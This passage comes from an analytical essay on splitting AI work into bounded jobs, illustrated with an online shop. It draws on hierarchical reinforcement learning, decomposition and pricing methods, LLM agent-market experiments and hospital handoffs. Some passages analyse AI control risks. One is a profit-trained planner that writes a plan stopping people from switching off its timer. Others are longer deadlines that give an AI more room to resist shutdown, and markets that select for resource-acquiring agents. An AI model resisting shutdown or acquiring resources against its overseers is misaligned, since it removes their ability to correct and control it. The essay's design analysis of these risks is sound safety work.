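One reason is speed, since the person becomes the slowest step. Suppose the shop's head engineer spends an hour ordering and checking each job, and the AI spends six hours doing it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it will finish its part in under four minutes, but the whole job will still take about 64 minutes because of the engineer's hour. That is less than seven times faster than before.

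People can also become the weakest step. In advanced chess, where humans play with computer help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they picked from moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, even ones as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. The same could happen in Drexler's open agency, where people also do the choosing. But a shop choosing between a better fraud check and faster accounts has no undisputed measure of success, as chess does.

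Gwern also claims, more surprisingly, that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a worker in the shop needs to know, to the nearest second, how long the partner bank makes refunds wait, and knows only that it's between 0 and 1,000 seconds. Past refunds have random delays, so a worker who can only read the records might need about a thousand of them. A worker who can send test refunds tries 500 seconds first, then 250 or 750, and needs only ten tests, since 2^10 is 1,024. For such toy problems, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). In a more famous case, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and reached professional strength, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

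Gwern adds a short proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always decline to act. If A is the set of things the tool can do and B is the agent's larger set, then the best result in B is at least as good as the best result in A. Gwern's conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing to train. The proof covers only the best possible agent, which developers may not end up with. It also leaves out safety, so a dangerous agent that performs slightly better counts as an improvement.

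The proof compares acting with advising, but the shop has to choose between a lasting agent and jobs that end. Drexler's services can act, as a self-driving car does, and the ten test refunds could be done in an afternoon. Many of the actions Gwern counts are much smaller, such as a neural network selecting which words in a sentence to weight most heavily. Translation systems do this all the time and remain bounded. The evidence, most of it from before 2020, is therefore a good reason to let workers explore within their jobs. It favors a lasting agent only where the valuable choices connect one job with another, such as spending a quiet week in February on tests that will make the jobs in June easier.

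A little freedom may also help a lot. In one of Gwern's own examples, from queueing theory, each customer looks at two queues and joins the shorter one. The longest waits are then far shorter than if each customer joins a queue at random. Looking at three or more queues adds comparatively little.

### Who integrates the integrators?

If the overseer is split into bounded jobs, something has to integrate those jobs, and splitting that integrator raises the same problem again. Drexler describes a similar structure for tasks that no existing service covers. They go to a service that develops new services, which is backed by broader and more expensive research systems that delegate the work to narrower ones. Each of these levels also needs something to integrate its parts.

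The harm from this regress depends partly on how much knowledge has to move upward. If one integrator can look after ten jobs, the shop's 200 jobs need 20 integrators, who need two above them, who need one at the top. That makes only 23 integrating jobs. If an ordinary job uses one unit of knowledge, and everyone passes a share s of what they know to the level above, then a first-level integrator receives 10s units, a second-level integrator 100s², and the top integrator 200s³.

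| Share passed up (s) | First level | Second level | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

If a twentieth is enough, the integrator at the top has less to understand than any worker, and the regress is harmless. Simon's thin links between parts would lead us to expect this case. If half has to move up, the top integrator must understand as much as 25 workers do, so splitting the integration has only moved the burden upward. A short report may also be a bad one, if it is short because somebody left out the bank's rule about refunds.

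The regress also arises over time. Even the top-level job ends on Friday, and on Monday something has to start the next one and give it a goal. A fixed procedure can do this harmlessly, because it doesn't plan ahead or gain anything from staying in use. For example, a timer can start the planning job every Monday with the same instructions, and a rule can settle a conflict that people have foreseen, such as by making overnight work give up memory first.

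A written plan can also end the regress, because somebody has made the tradeoffs in advance. This works as long as the plan covers what happens. But 20 events that may or may not happen have more than a million possible combinations, and nobody will write instructions for all of them, so at some point the plan has to include an instruction to call a planner. Soares's argument is strongest here.

A person can also end the regress. The head engineer can decide on Monday what the program is for and which jobs should take lower priority. This works because the engineer is there from week to week and the shop already trusts the engineer to choose, but it takes the engineer's time.

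The regress becomes harmful when parts that look harmless combine into the open-ended agent that people were trying to avoid. Readers of Drexler's report have discussed two bounded services, one that thinks for an hour and writes a plan and another that carries out the next step. Suppose a timer starts them repeatedly, and they have access to the log and the shop's bank account and are instructed to keep increasing profits. The planner still never runs for longer than an hour, but the system as a whole is an open-ended agent because it pursues a goal over an unlimited period and chooses its own next tasks.

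Splitting still helps, because the plan is written down and a person can read it before anyone acts on it. The planner may also not care about its own survival. But if its developers trained it to write whatever plan leads to the highest profits over ten years, it could still use its hour to write one that stops people from switching off the timer. So the standing instruction needs limits, just as the individual jobs do. An instruction like "start selling in euros by June, then stop" has an end, unlike "keep increasing profits".

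A limited instruction and a fixed procedure are safe only while they suit the work, and somebody has to notice when they no longer do. If the shop begins selling in Asia, its overnight work will run while customers there are awake, and the rule about memory will slow their payments. The shop could order a monthly job to check whether each of its rules still makes sense. A worker on that job would probably catch the memory problem but could easily miss the three clashing date formats, because the shop had no rule about dates to check.

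## How much is lost when each subtask is optimized alone

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers can calculate exactly how much reward is lost when the program learns to do each part of a task well without regard to the rest. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a programmer divides a task into subtasks, each with its own goal and stopping point. For each subtask, the program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation.

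*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of optimality. A set of policies is recursively optimal if each policy is the best one for its own subtask, given the policies of any smaller subtasks it relies on. It is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward that the division into subtasks allows. A recursively optimal set can earn far less reward than a hierarchically optimal one.

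### Two doors

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal elsewhere in the building. The left door is 3 steps away, and the goal is another 10 steps from there. The right door is 5 steps away, and the goal is only 4 steps from there. The programmer splits the trip into "leave the room as fast as possible" and "go from the door to the goal". The robot takes the nearer left door and needs 13 steps in all, when going through the right door would have taken 9. Its policies are recursively optimal because it did each subtask as well as possible, but they are not hierarchically optimal because the whole trip took longer than necessary.

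Dietterich shows how to correct the robot's choice in a similar maze. The programmer gives each door a penalty equal to the length of the rest of the trip. Only the difference between the doors matters, so a penalty of 10 − 4 = 6 on the left door is enough. The total for the left door is now 3 + 6 = 9, so the robot leaves by the right door.

From this starting point, any charge above 2 would have worked, but a charge of 6 leads the robot to the better door from anywhere in the room. If the robot starts 1 step from the left door and 8 from the right, the left route is shorter, at 11 steps against 12. With a charge of 6 the robot still goes left (7 against 8), but with a charge of 8 it would wrongly go right.

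Now suppose the goal moves to a spot 4 steps from the left door and 10 from the right. The left route now takes 7 steps and the right route 15. If the old penalty is still in place, the robot takes the right route. With no penalty it would have taken the left, so an outdated penalty can be worse than none.

Somebody therefore has to recompute the penalty for each door whenever the goal moves, which requires knowing the way from each door to the goal. Dietterich describes an automatic method by Dean and Lin that starts with estimated penalties, solves the subtasks, calculates what each exit was worth, and repeats the process with updated penalties. It reaches a hierarchically optimal result, but solving the subtasks repeatedly isn't always faster than solving the undivided problem.

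Another remedy is to make the destination part of the subtask, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out. The best door for "leave the room on the way to the kitchen" can differ from the best door for "leave the room on the way to the garage". But the robot can then no longer learn one way of leaving and use it everywhere. Dietterich deliberately chose the weaker standard because subtasks are easier to learn and reuse when they don't depend on context.

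The online shop involves a choice like the one between doors. Suppose the worker on euro refunds can either write the exchange rate straight into the refund code, which takes 3 hours, or build a converter that other code can share, which takes 5. Adding euros to payments and accounts then takes another 10 hours without the converter, or 4 with it. The six-hour limit on the refund job allows either choice, so a suitable penalty for skipping the converter would lead the worker to build it. If the limit were four hours, the worker would not have time to build the converter, and no penalty could help. The best possible total under that division of the work would be 13 hours, which would count as hierarchically optimal even though a single worker could have finished everything in 9.

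### What the worker leaves out

David Andre and Stuart Russell split the value of a choice into three parts, which Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, write as

Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e.

Q_r is the expected reward while carrying out the chosen action. Q_c is the reward from then until the current subtask ends, and Q_e is everything after that. If each step costs 1, the robot's first step has these values:

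| First step toward | Q_r | Q_c | Q_e | Without Q_e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | −1 | −2 | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| Right door | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 | −9 |

Dietterich's method learns only Q_r and Q_c, which omit the value of what happens after the subtask ends, so the left door looks better. An isolated episode omits this value too, because the worker's deadline, budget and stated result all concern what happens before the job ends.

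A worker that optimizes only its own subtask has no stake in later events, which is much of what makes bounded tasks attractive for safety, but it also ignores how its work affects later subtasks. A penalty based on the state in which the worker leaves things restores some of that tradeoff without giving the worker a longer horizon, although whoever sets the penalty still has to look further ahead.

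Q_e is often hard to learn because it can depend on almost every variable that affects the future, and the number of quantities to learn grows exponentially with the number of variables. Marthi and colleagues show that much of this work is often unnecessary, because the worker needs to consider only what its own choices affect and what matters to the level above. In their example, a taxi driver who owns stocks doesn't have to check the NASDAQ before turning left, even though the NASDAQ affects how well the driver's year will go.

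They also treat a harder case, in which traffic changes over time and heavy traffic brings a toll. Accepting a long trip now means serving the next passenger in different traffic. The part of the program that chooses passengers can still work without a model of the traffic, as long as the level above supplies how much it will matter when and where the taxi becomes free. This is a precise version of Simon's idea that parts of a system often depend on each other only in an aggregate way. This separation no longer works neatly if the driver can also choose between a slow, safe road and a fast, dangerous one, because the best choice of road then depends on the traffic.

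The worker can ignore Q_e when a subtask can end in only one state. If a taxi has to drive to a fixed address, it ends up in the same place whichever streets it takes, so nothing that follows depends on the route. But if the taxi has a fuel tank, different routes leave it with different amounts of fuel, and Q_e matters again. Dietterich remarks that earlier researchers hadn't noticed the gap between the two standards because each of their subtasks had only one possible end state.

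### The same link can cost a lot or nothing

Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes (2008), in *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, simulated a vehicle in a world of two rooms, with fuel only in the left room and the goal in the right. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, lost another 10 if it moved on an empty tank, and earned 10 for reaching the goal. When each subtask was optimized alone (recursive optimality), the vehicle left by the lower door without refueling and scored −50, which works out to ten moves, the last five on an empty tank. When the subtasks were optimized together (hierarchical optimality), it stopped for fuel, left by the upper door and scored 3. When the researchers added a subsidy for leaving the first room in a useful state, their program also learned to stop for fuel.

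They then tried a larger taxi world with 5,500 possible states, also with limited fuel, which Dietterich had suggested as an example where the two standards give different results. They found very little difference between the standards, and none from several starting positions. Similarly, in a taxi world without fuel, Marthi and colleagues found that a program that ignored Q_e was only slightly worse than the best one. It took generous passengers to remote places a little too often.

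These worlds are tiny and artificial, so their scores can't be used to predict the shop's results. They do show that the loss depends on how two jobs are linked, not just whether they are. Optimizing each job alone lost so much in the two-room world because the best way to finish the first job was a terrible way to start the second.

### Searching a problem in pieces

To set a charge on each option, somebody has to know what it leads to. People designing something new usually find this out only by trying, and researchers in economics and management have simulated what happens when designers divide the search.

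Marengo and Dosi (2005) conclude in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* that a decentralized organization is unlikely ever to produce the best solution if the parts of a problem depend strongly on one another. Their model represents a problem as a row of switches, each set to 0 or 1, and ranks every possible combination of settings. A division of labor groups the switches into blocks. Workers can change switches in only one block at a time, and they keep a change only if it improves the whole.

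In one example with three switches, the best setting is 100 and the second best is 010. If each worker controls one switch and the current setting is 010, changing any one switch makes things worse, so all three workers stop there. Of the eight possible starting points, three always lead to 010 (counting 010 itself), and four can lead to either 010 or 100, depending on who moves first. If one worker instead controls the first two switches and can change both at once, the search can reach 100 from any starting point.

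The workers in this model already judge every change by its effect on the whole, so giving them the missing Q_e wouldn't help. Their problem is that they can't make two changes together. An integrator who only approves or rejects proposals from separate workers has the same problem, because each half of the improvement looks bad by itself.

Larger blocks take longer to search. Thirty switches treated as one block have more than a billion settings (2^30). Split into five blocks of six, they have 64 settings per block, or 320 in all, and treated separately they have only 60. Searching each switch separately is therefore very quick, but it can easily end at a mediocre solution.

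Marengo and Dosi also looked for the finest division that would still guarantee the best result. In randomly generated problems, even a little interdependence spread across all the parts left almost everything in a single block. People who don't insist on the best solution can often find a good one with a looser division. Marengo and Dosi prove that finding the ideal division is harder than solving the problem itself, so nobody can count on starting with it.

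They also found that once a search has come close to a good solution, dividing the problem more finely can usually finish the job faster and reach the same solution. The shop might therefore do better to have one worker settle the design of the euro system before ordering separate jobs.

### Too many pieces or too few

In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) kept the links in a problem fixed and varied how finely people divided it. Their simulated organization had 30 yes-or-no decisions in five natural groups of six, with many links inside each group and a few between groups. Each decision contributed a random amount between 0 and 1 that depended on that decision and the ones linked to it. Performance was the average of the 30 contributions, so a random starting point scored about 0.5.

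The researchers then gave the decisions to equal-sized teams, which didn't always match the natural groups. In every round, each team tried reversing one of its decisions and kept the change if its own part improved. Unlike the workers in Marengo and Dosi's model, the teams ignored their effect on everyone else. These are averages over 100 runs:

| Number of teams | Performance after 100 rounds |
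|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 |
| 5 (the natural groups) | 0.680 |
| 30 | between 0.565 and 0.575 |

Thirty teams improved about three-fifths less than five teams did. They also stopped making progress after about ten rounds, because each team's improvement kept undoing another's. The single team was slow but did not stall, and it reached 0.685 by round 1,000. It had tried 1,000 changes by then, while the 30 teams had tried 3,000 in their first 100 rounds and improved much less. Having slightly too few or too many teams did little harm, since three or six teams did about as well as five.

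When ten simulated firms searched only by copying parts from one another, too many pieces did less damage than too few. This gives some support to Drexler's open agency, where people and AI critics choose among competing proposals. But when the firms both copied and experimented, very fine divisions again did worst, because copying and experimenting kept undoing each other's changes.

Some disturbance between teams can be useful, since it may push an organization out of a mediocre arrangement. In *Balancing Search and Stability*, Rivkin and Siggelkow simulate firms that differ in how decisions affect one another, how they divide those decisions among departments, and whether they reward managers for their department's results or the whole firm's. They argue that a successful organization must search widely for good combinations of decisions but also settle on the good ones it finds. Rewarding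 departmental results may therefore do little harm where departments seldom affect each other, and a lot where they constantly do.

Ethiraj and Levinthal give a real example from Intel, which divided the design of its Itanium chip among separate groups in a team of up to 500 people. When the groups first put their modules together, the design was too big to manufacture economically. Each module had kept growing as its designers refined it, and Intel solved the problem only by switching to a new manufacturing process, which delayed the chip by a few months. Engineers then sped up the slowest signals, but many of their changes upset the timing of other modules, whose designers had to rework them. The designers knew from the start that the modules would have to share one piece of silicon, but they discovered many of the timing problems only during the work.

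### What the size of the loss depends on

The two-door case suggests an upper limit on the loss. The left door saves the robot 2 steps inside the room but adds 6 outside, for a net loss of 4. In general, a worker who finishes a job in the fewest steps loses at most the difference between the best and worst exits, measured in the steps needed for everything that follows. For a series of jobs, the limit on the total loss is the sum of the limits for each job.

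Suppose the way workers finish each of the shop's 200 jobs changes the time needed for later work by at most half an hour. The loss over the year is then at most 100 hours, compared with up to 1,200 hours for the jobs themselves. If the difference can be five hours, the limit rises to 1,000 hours. The actual loss could still be small, because the quickest way to finish a job may also be the best for later jobs. The shop would need to know how many of its jobs can affect later work that much. The limit also doesn't cover improvements that require two workers to change something together.

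The loss depends just as much on whether anyone knows about the links between subtasks beforehand. If the head engineer knows that payments and accounts will need euros, the order for the refund job can require a shared currency converter. But a worker who picks a date format in January also affects later work, and nobody can weigh that effect correctly without foreseeing the customer statements the shop will want in December. Changing conditions make this harder. Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004) found in *The Value and Costs of Modularity* that modular search is inefficient in highly volatile environments, even simple ones.

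When designers don't know which subtasks depend on each other, Ethiraj and Levinthal advise them to err toward larger pieces. For AI, this advice has a drawback that their simulation didn't include. A larger job usually needs a later deadline, which gives the AI more time in which it could benefit from resisting shutdown.

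## Coordination by prices without a central integrator

The third view is that nobody has to understand the whole program if every worker pays the right price for what it takes from the others. The head engineer wouldn't have to compare the fraud check with the monthly accounts. The shop could also keep its jobs short, since it wouldn't have to merge two jobs just because they compete for memory on the same server.

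The classic case for prices is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among everyone in it. Much of this knowledge concerns temporary circumstances, such as a machine that is idle this week or a ship about to sail half empty. A planner's statistics lump such cases together and lose the details that matter. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

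That person still needs to know how a decision affects everyone else, and Hayek thought prices supply most of that information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price goes up, so manufacturers use less tin and switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Hardly any of these people know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to.

Hayek adds that a single mind with all the facts would also need numbers like these, because it couldn't reconsider every connection in the economy after each small change. Such a number is a shadow price. It measures the value to the whole of one more unit of a shared resource, and each subtask is charged that amount for every unit it uses. For an AI worker, the charge could be a deduction from the score its developers use to judge its work, rather than real money.

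### Finding the price

Engineers can find shadow prices with a method called dual decomposition. In *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008) describe a master program that sets a price, from which each part of the system calculates how much to request. The program raises the price when the requests total more than the supply and lowers it when they total less.

Suppose the shop has bought some memory and now has 10 gigabytes to share. With x gigabytes, the fraud check (subtask A) is worth 20x − x² dollars a day. With y gigabytes, the accounts (subtask B) are worth 12y − y². Each extra gigabyte adds less value than the one before. An equal split is worth $75 + $35 = $110 a day.

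Now the master program charges p dollars for each gigabyte. A little more memory is worth 20 − 2x per gigabyte to worker A, who stops asking for more when this equals p. So A requests x = 10 − p/2, and by the same reasoning B requests y = 6 − p/2. Together they want 16 − p gigabytes, which is 6 − p too many. The program starts with a price of 0 and raises it each round by half the excess:

| Price | A requests | B requests | Excess demand |
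|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 7.75 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 5.25 | 7.375 | 3.375 | 0.75 |
| approaching 6 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Every round halves the price's remaining distance to 6. At that price A takes 7 gigabytes and B takes 3, which gives $91 + $27 = $118 a day.

No other split can do better. At a price of $6 per gigabyte, A can have at most $49 left after paying for memory, and B at most $9. Together they can pay at most $60, because there are only 10 gigabytes. The total value is what the workers keep plus what they pay, so it can't be more than 49 + 9 + 60 = $118. This limit is called the dual bound, and here the shop reaches it.

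Worker A did not need to be told that B existed. The master program used only the total of the requests and the size of the server, and had no access to either formula. The final price also shows that the shop should buy a little more memory if it costs less than $6 a day per gigabyte. A whole extra gigabyte would add only $5.50 a day in value, because each additional amount of memory is worth less than the last.

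Boyd and colleagues point out that requests can exceed the limit until the price settles. At a price of 3, for example, the workers want 13 gigabytes. Either they have to plan in several rounds before either starts work, or somebody has to trim their requests. The program also has to adjust the price in small steps. If it changed the price by twice the excess in this example, the price would alternate between 0 and 12 forever.

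### Work that comes in whole pieces

The method worked because a little less memory made each job only a little worse. Suppose instead that 10 units of a resource are available for two jobs, each worth 10 if it gets at least 6 units and nothing otherwise. The best the shop can do is complete one job, but no price by itself selects exactly one. If the price is below 10/6, or about 1.67 per unit, both workers request 6 units, for a total of 12. Above that price neither worker requests any, and at exactly that price both are indifferent between buying and not buying.

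At any price p, the dual bound is 10p plus the profit the two jobs could make at that price, or 10p + 2 × max(0, 10 − 6p). Its lowest value is 16.67, at p = 10/6, while the best achievable value is 10. The difference of 6.67 is the duality gap, which equals what the four leftover units would be worth if two-thirds of a job produced two-thirds of the value.

The gap stays the same size in these larger versions of the problem:

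| Jobs | Units available | Dual bound | True best | Gap as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 16.67 | 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 100 | 166.7 | 160 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 16,666.7 | 16,660 | 0.04% |

A theorem by Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman explains why. *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) traces its first appearance to Ross Starr's work on markets where the usual smooth curves don't apply. Suppose each all-or-nothing job is replaced with a smoothed one, in which half the units earn half the value. If the jobs share m limits, the theorem implies that some best plan for the smoothed jobs gives only about m of them a useless fraction. Every other job gets an amount that makes sense for the real job.

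Jean-Pierre Aubin and Ivar Ekeland turned this into a limit on the duality gap. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) gives a slightly tighter version. Let ρ be the most that smoothing can overstate the value of a job. The gap is no larger than the sum of the m largest values of ρ, however many jobs there are. In the example, ρ is 10, because a job with almost 6 units is worth nothing while its smoothed version is worth almost 10. There is one shared limit, so the gap cannot exceed 10. As the shop adds jobs and resources, the total value grows, so the gap matters less.

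Even when the gap is small, a price may not pick the right jobs. If 20 jobs each need 6 units and there are 100 units to share, giving each job 5 is optimal on the smoothed curves but completes no jobs. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) notes that the classic proof shows a good allocation exists but not how to construct it. Udell and Boyd construct one by choosing a random direction and going as far as possible in it among the best smoothed plans. This almost always ends at a corner, where 16 jobs get 6 units each and another gets the remaining 4. But the program that does this needs every job's smoothed value curve, which is much more information than the total of their requests.

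Identical jobs are an especially awkward case. If one of the two were worth 10 and the other 9, any price between 1.50 and 1.67 would select the better one.

The number of shared limits is a more serious problem. If the shop's 200 jobs share only memory, money and the head engineer's time, there are three limits, and the gap is at most the value of about three jobs. But if 300 pairs of jobs each have to agree on something, there are more limits than jobs, and the bound no longer rules out a loss on every job. So prices guarantee a small gap only when the work has few of the links that Simon hoped would be rare.

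### What prices leave out

The three workers who stored dates in different formats weren't using up anything scarce, so there was no quantity to charge for. Dual decomposition can sometimes make workers agree. Boyd and colleagues give each part of a system its own copy of a shared quantity, charge for any difference between the copies, and, if necessary, replace both with their average. Averaging works for a delivery time or a temperature, but there is no useful average of a date format that puts the month first and one that puts the day first. Somebody also has to notice that the formats should match before anyone can charge for a mismatch. A shared style is even harder to price, because no single job contains it.

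Prices also leave out side effects that nobody measures. The worker who removed the sixty-second wait lost no reward when refunds failed a few days later. The shop could hold back part of the worker's reward until refunds had gone through reliably for a month. This would encourage more care but also give the worker a stake in events after the job ended, which the deadline was supposed to prevent.

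A price also can't replace context. Hayek's manufacturers didn't need to know why tin was scarce, but the worker in September needed to know the reason for the wait. A $500 charge for changing the refund code might have discouraged that worker from touching it, but it would have discouraged useful changes just as much.

Hayek was also writing about people with their own purposes, whose relative importance only they know, whereas the fraud check has no purpose apart from the shop's. The worker on the fraud check may know how memory affects how many frauds it catches, but not how much the shop should value catching one compared with finishing the accounts an hour earlier. The formulas 20x − x² and 12y − y² already include that judgment, so somebody had to make it to write them.

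So the example still has an integrator, but it has much less to do. It decides what results are worth and how much of each resource is available, and it can leave the rest to the price rule. This is closer to a plan that Hayek opposed. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued in the 1930s and 1940s that a planning board could guide an economy by setting prices, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recount in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*.

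### Why companies give orders

Companies rarely use prices to coordinate work internally. The Economist's *Coase's theory of the firm* observes that employees usually change departments because a manager told them to, not because the other department pays more. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) attributes this to the cost of using markets. People have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, so it is often cheaper to have someone in charge.

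In the memory example, the best split is worth $8 a day more than an equal one. Four rounds of prices require each worker to make four plans, so if a plan costs $1, the search uses up the first day's entire gain. That is worthwhile if the split will last all year, but not if it will last only six hours.

Coase also stressed that an employment contract can leave the details for later. If the head engineer discovers in March that three employees are using different date formats, one instruction can settle it. Three outside contractors could each reply that their contract doesn't mention dates. This is one reason behind the "make or buy" choice that Hanson discusses. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?* conjectures that there may be a general tradeoff, in which every reduction in what the center must know increases everyone else's transaction costs.

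An integrator who does step in can set either a price or a limit. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out a rule for choosing between them in pollution control, where a government can tax or cap emissions but doesn't know exactly what it will cost companies to cut them. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) restates the rule that a price is better when the slope of the marginal benefit is less than the slope of the marginal cost, and a limit is better when the reverse is true. A price therefore suits cases where going somewhat over the target does harm only in proportion to the excess.

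Suppose the shop sets its price of $6 in advance, but memory turns out to be more useful to the fraud check than expected, at 24x − x². Worker A now takes 9 gigabytes and B still takes 3, for a total of 12. If the shop can rent the extra two gigabytes at $6 each, the total value after rent is $150, compared with $146 if it had fixed the shares at 7 and 3. But if the server has only 10 gigabytes and crashes when it runs out, the fixed shares are much safer, and they yield only $2 less than the best possible split of 8 and 2. The shop should therefore probably ration the memory on its own server and charge for computing that it can rent.

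### Do AI agents know what they are worth?

In a series of papers in the 1980s, Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed running computer systems as markets. Researchers have recently begun testing versions of this idea with language models.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig doubt that Hayek's argument will still hold in its old form as AI spreads. A company can now learn from its sales data many of the things about customers that only a local shopkeeper used to know. In their model of a headquarters and two local managers, once local knowledge can be transferred, central control is sure to be better if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ measures how much more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs everything together, and α is the share of that effort's productivity the manager could achieve alone. If α is 0.2, central control is sure to be better when joint direction raises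 productivity by more than 60 percent. AI workers may be an extreme case, since an integrator can read the full log of their work and has no such access to a human employee's thoughts.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) reply in *MarketBench* that much knowledge remains local even when everyone knows which models are available. It is hard to predict from outside whether a particular model will succeed at a particular task, and success also depends on the model's tools and stored information. A market could use this knowledge if the models had it, so Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models released in 2025 to forecast their own results on 93 software faults.

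The forecasts were poor. The models fixed 75 to 81 percent of the faults, but their average predictions ranged from 61 to 93 percent. They were even worse at predicting how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) they would use. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted about 1,800 tokens for a typical task and used about 56,000.

Fradkin and Krishnan then compared two ways of assigning 50 of the tasks to the same six models. The models solved 27 tasks when a central model assigned the work and 23 when they bid for it, partly because the overconfident Gemini won too often. They solved 28 when they were given a summary of their own record before bidding. But an earlier run of bidding without summaries had solved 29, so chance could explain all these differences. The forecasts are stronger evidence than these results, though newer models may predict their own success more accurately.

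Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports a smaller trial by Krishnan with a more favorable result for markets. On 15 tasks, three bidding models scored an average of 7.2 out of 10 and cost $1.34. One strong model working alone also scored 7.2, for $1.69. A strong model that delegated parts of the work scored 6.7 and cost $5.33. The market did best on reasoning problems, where a second model could try after the first had failed. The lone model did best on programming, which Krishnan attributes to the need to keep a whole design in mind. These results are only suggestive, because there were five tasks of each kind and much of the market's lead in reasoning came from a single probability problem. But they fit the idea that markets are better at finding a capable worker than at making several workers' results fit together.

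### Selling unfinished work

A market can also link jobs that follow one another. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), each agent buys the unfinished task from the previous agent, works on it and sells it to the next. Only the last agent gets the reward for the finished task, but the others earn money if they leave the task in a state that the next agent will pay well for. The resale price therefore gives each agent a reason to consider the later value that an isolated worker ignores. In the two-door maze, a buyer would pay 6 more for a robot at the right door than for one at the left, and this difference would recreate the penalty without anyone having to calculate it.

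Gemp and colleagues tried this with agents that search separate collections of documents and an agent that writes the final answer. The market answered 73.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 48.4 percent for a single central agent using the same language model. A central agent with a stronger model reached 78.8 percent, at about ten times the market's cost. However, the market's agents had learned to bid by practicing on such questions, while the central agent followed a general method for reasoning and using tools, so training may explain part of the difference. The training method mattered a great deal, since a market whose agents learned by another standard method scored only 40.0 percent. On a different set of questions, the market and the central agent tied at about 85 percent.

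The market needs competition. In a simulated chain of translators with only one agent for each step, a buyer with no rivals offered almost nothing. The agents before it could no longer cover their costs, and bankruptcies spread back through the chain. With four competitors for each step, all the bidding methods worked.

The memory example has the same weakness. Suppose worker A takes into account that its requests push up the price, while B responds only to the price it sees. A does best by requesting only 4.67 gigabytes, which brings the price down to $1.33. A's gain after paying for memory rises from $49 to about $65, but the total value falls to $107, less than an equal split would give. With hundreds of workers, each would have little influence on the price and so little reason to request less.

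In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), a market decides which agents survive as well as which one takes each step. Agents bid for each step, pay the previous agent, and pay rent. The system copies the richest agents with small changes and replaces the bankrupt ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a single agent that could do all the work scored 51.9 percent. Agents that could each do only part of it scored 57.0 percent in their best run but averaged 43.9 percent over several runs.

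On financial research, the full system averaged 52.5 percent. It averaged 48.0 percent without auctions and 26.0 percent without new agents based on the failed ones. Most of the benefit there seems to have come from replacing failed agents, which an ordinary manager can also do.

This kind of selection could work against the purpose of bounded tasks. The agents keep their wealth between tasks, and the system makes more copies of those that accumulate it. With much more capable agents, developers might end up selecting for skill at acquiring resources in general. The agents in the resale market try to profit only from their current transaction, which is closer to a bounded task.

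### Who sets the rules?

These markets are more centralized than their descriptions suggest. In the document search, one language model scored each agent's relevance to the current state of the task before the bidding. Gemp and colleagues list this central assessor as a limitation. It accounted for nearly half of the market's cost in the main test and more than 90 percent in the test where the market only tied. *IEMAS* (2026) describes an auction in which the platform likewise predicts the agents' performance and cost before matching them to tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan also recommend scoring bids with central information about each bidder's reliability.

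Somebody also has to choose the sizes of the rent and the rewards. When Qi and colleagues multiplied the rent by ten, or made the rewards much smaller or larger, the average score in mathematics fell from 43.9 percent to between 39.0 and 41.8 percent. Agents also may not create a market if nobody builds one for them. In an experiment by Imas and Krishnan, reported in an essay on the economics site Knowledge Problem, AI agents failed to develop prices by themselves. When everyone in the simulated market used an agent, congestion reduced the benefits by 88 percent until a price mechanism was introduced.

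A price rule can therefore be one of the fixed procedures that replace an open-ended integrator for scarce resources. Like the others, it works only while somebody keeps it up to date. B's formula, for example, will stay 12y − y² until somebody rewrites it, however much the value of the accounts changes.

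## What hospital shift handoffs show about passing on context

The worker in September needs a handoff to learn why the refund code waits sixty seconds, because a price doesn't include that information. The best measurements of how well handoffs work probably come from hospitals. A patient may need care around the clock for days, but no doctor can stay awake that long, so doctors hand the work from one shift to the next. Hospitals keep records of what happens to patients, so researchers can count mistakes and compare ways of handing off.

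### What the next doctor needs to know

Suppose a child arrives with pneumonia in the afternoon, and the doctor who admits her goes home at seven. The night doctor needs to know how sick the child is, what treatment she is getting, what to do if her oxygen level falls, and that a blood test is due back at ten. The night doctor also needs to know why the day doctor avoided the usual antibiotic. Without the reason, the night doctor might switch her to it, much as the worker in September removed the wait.

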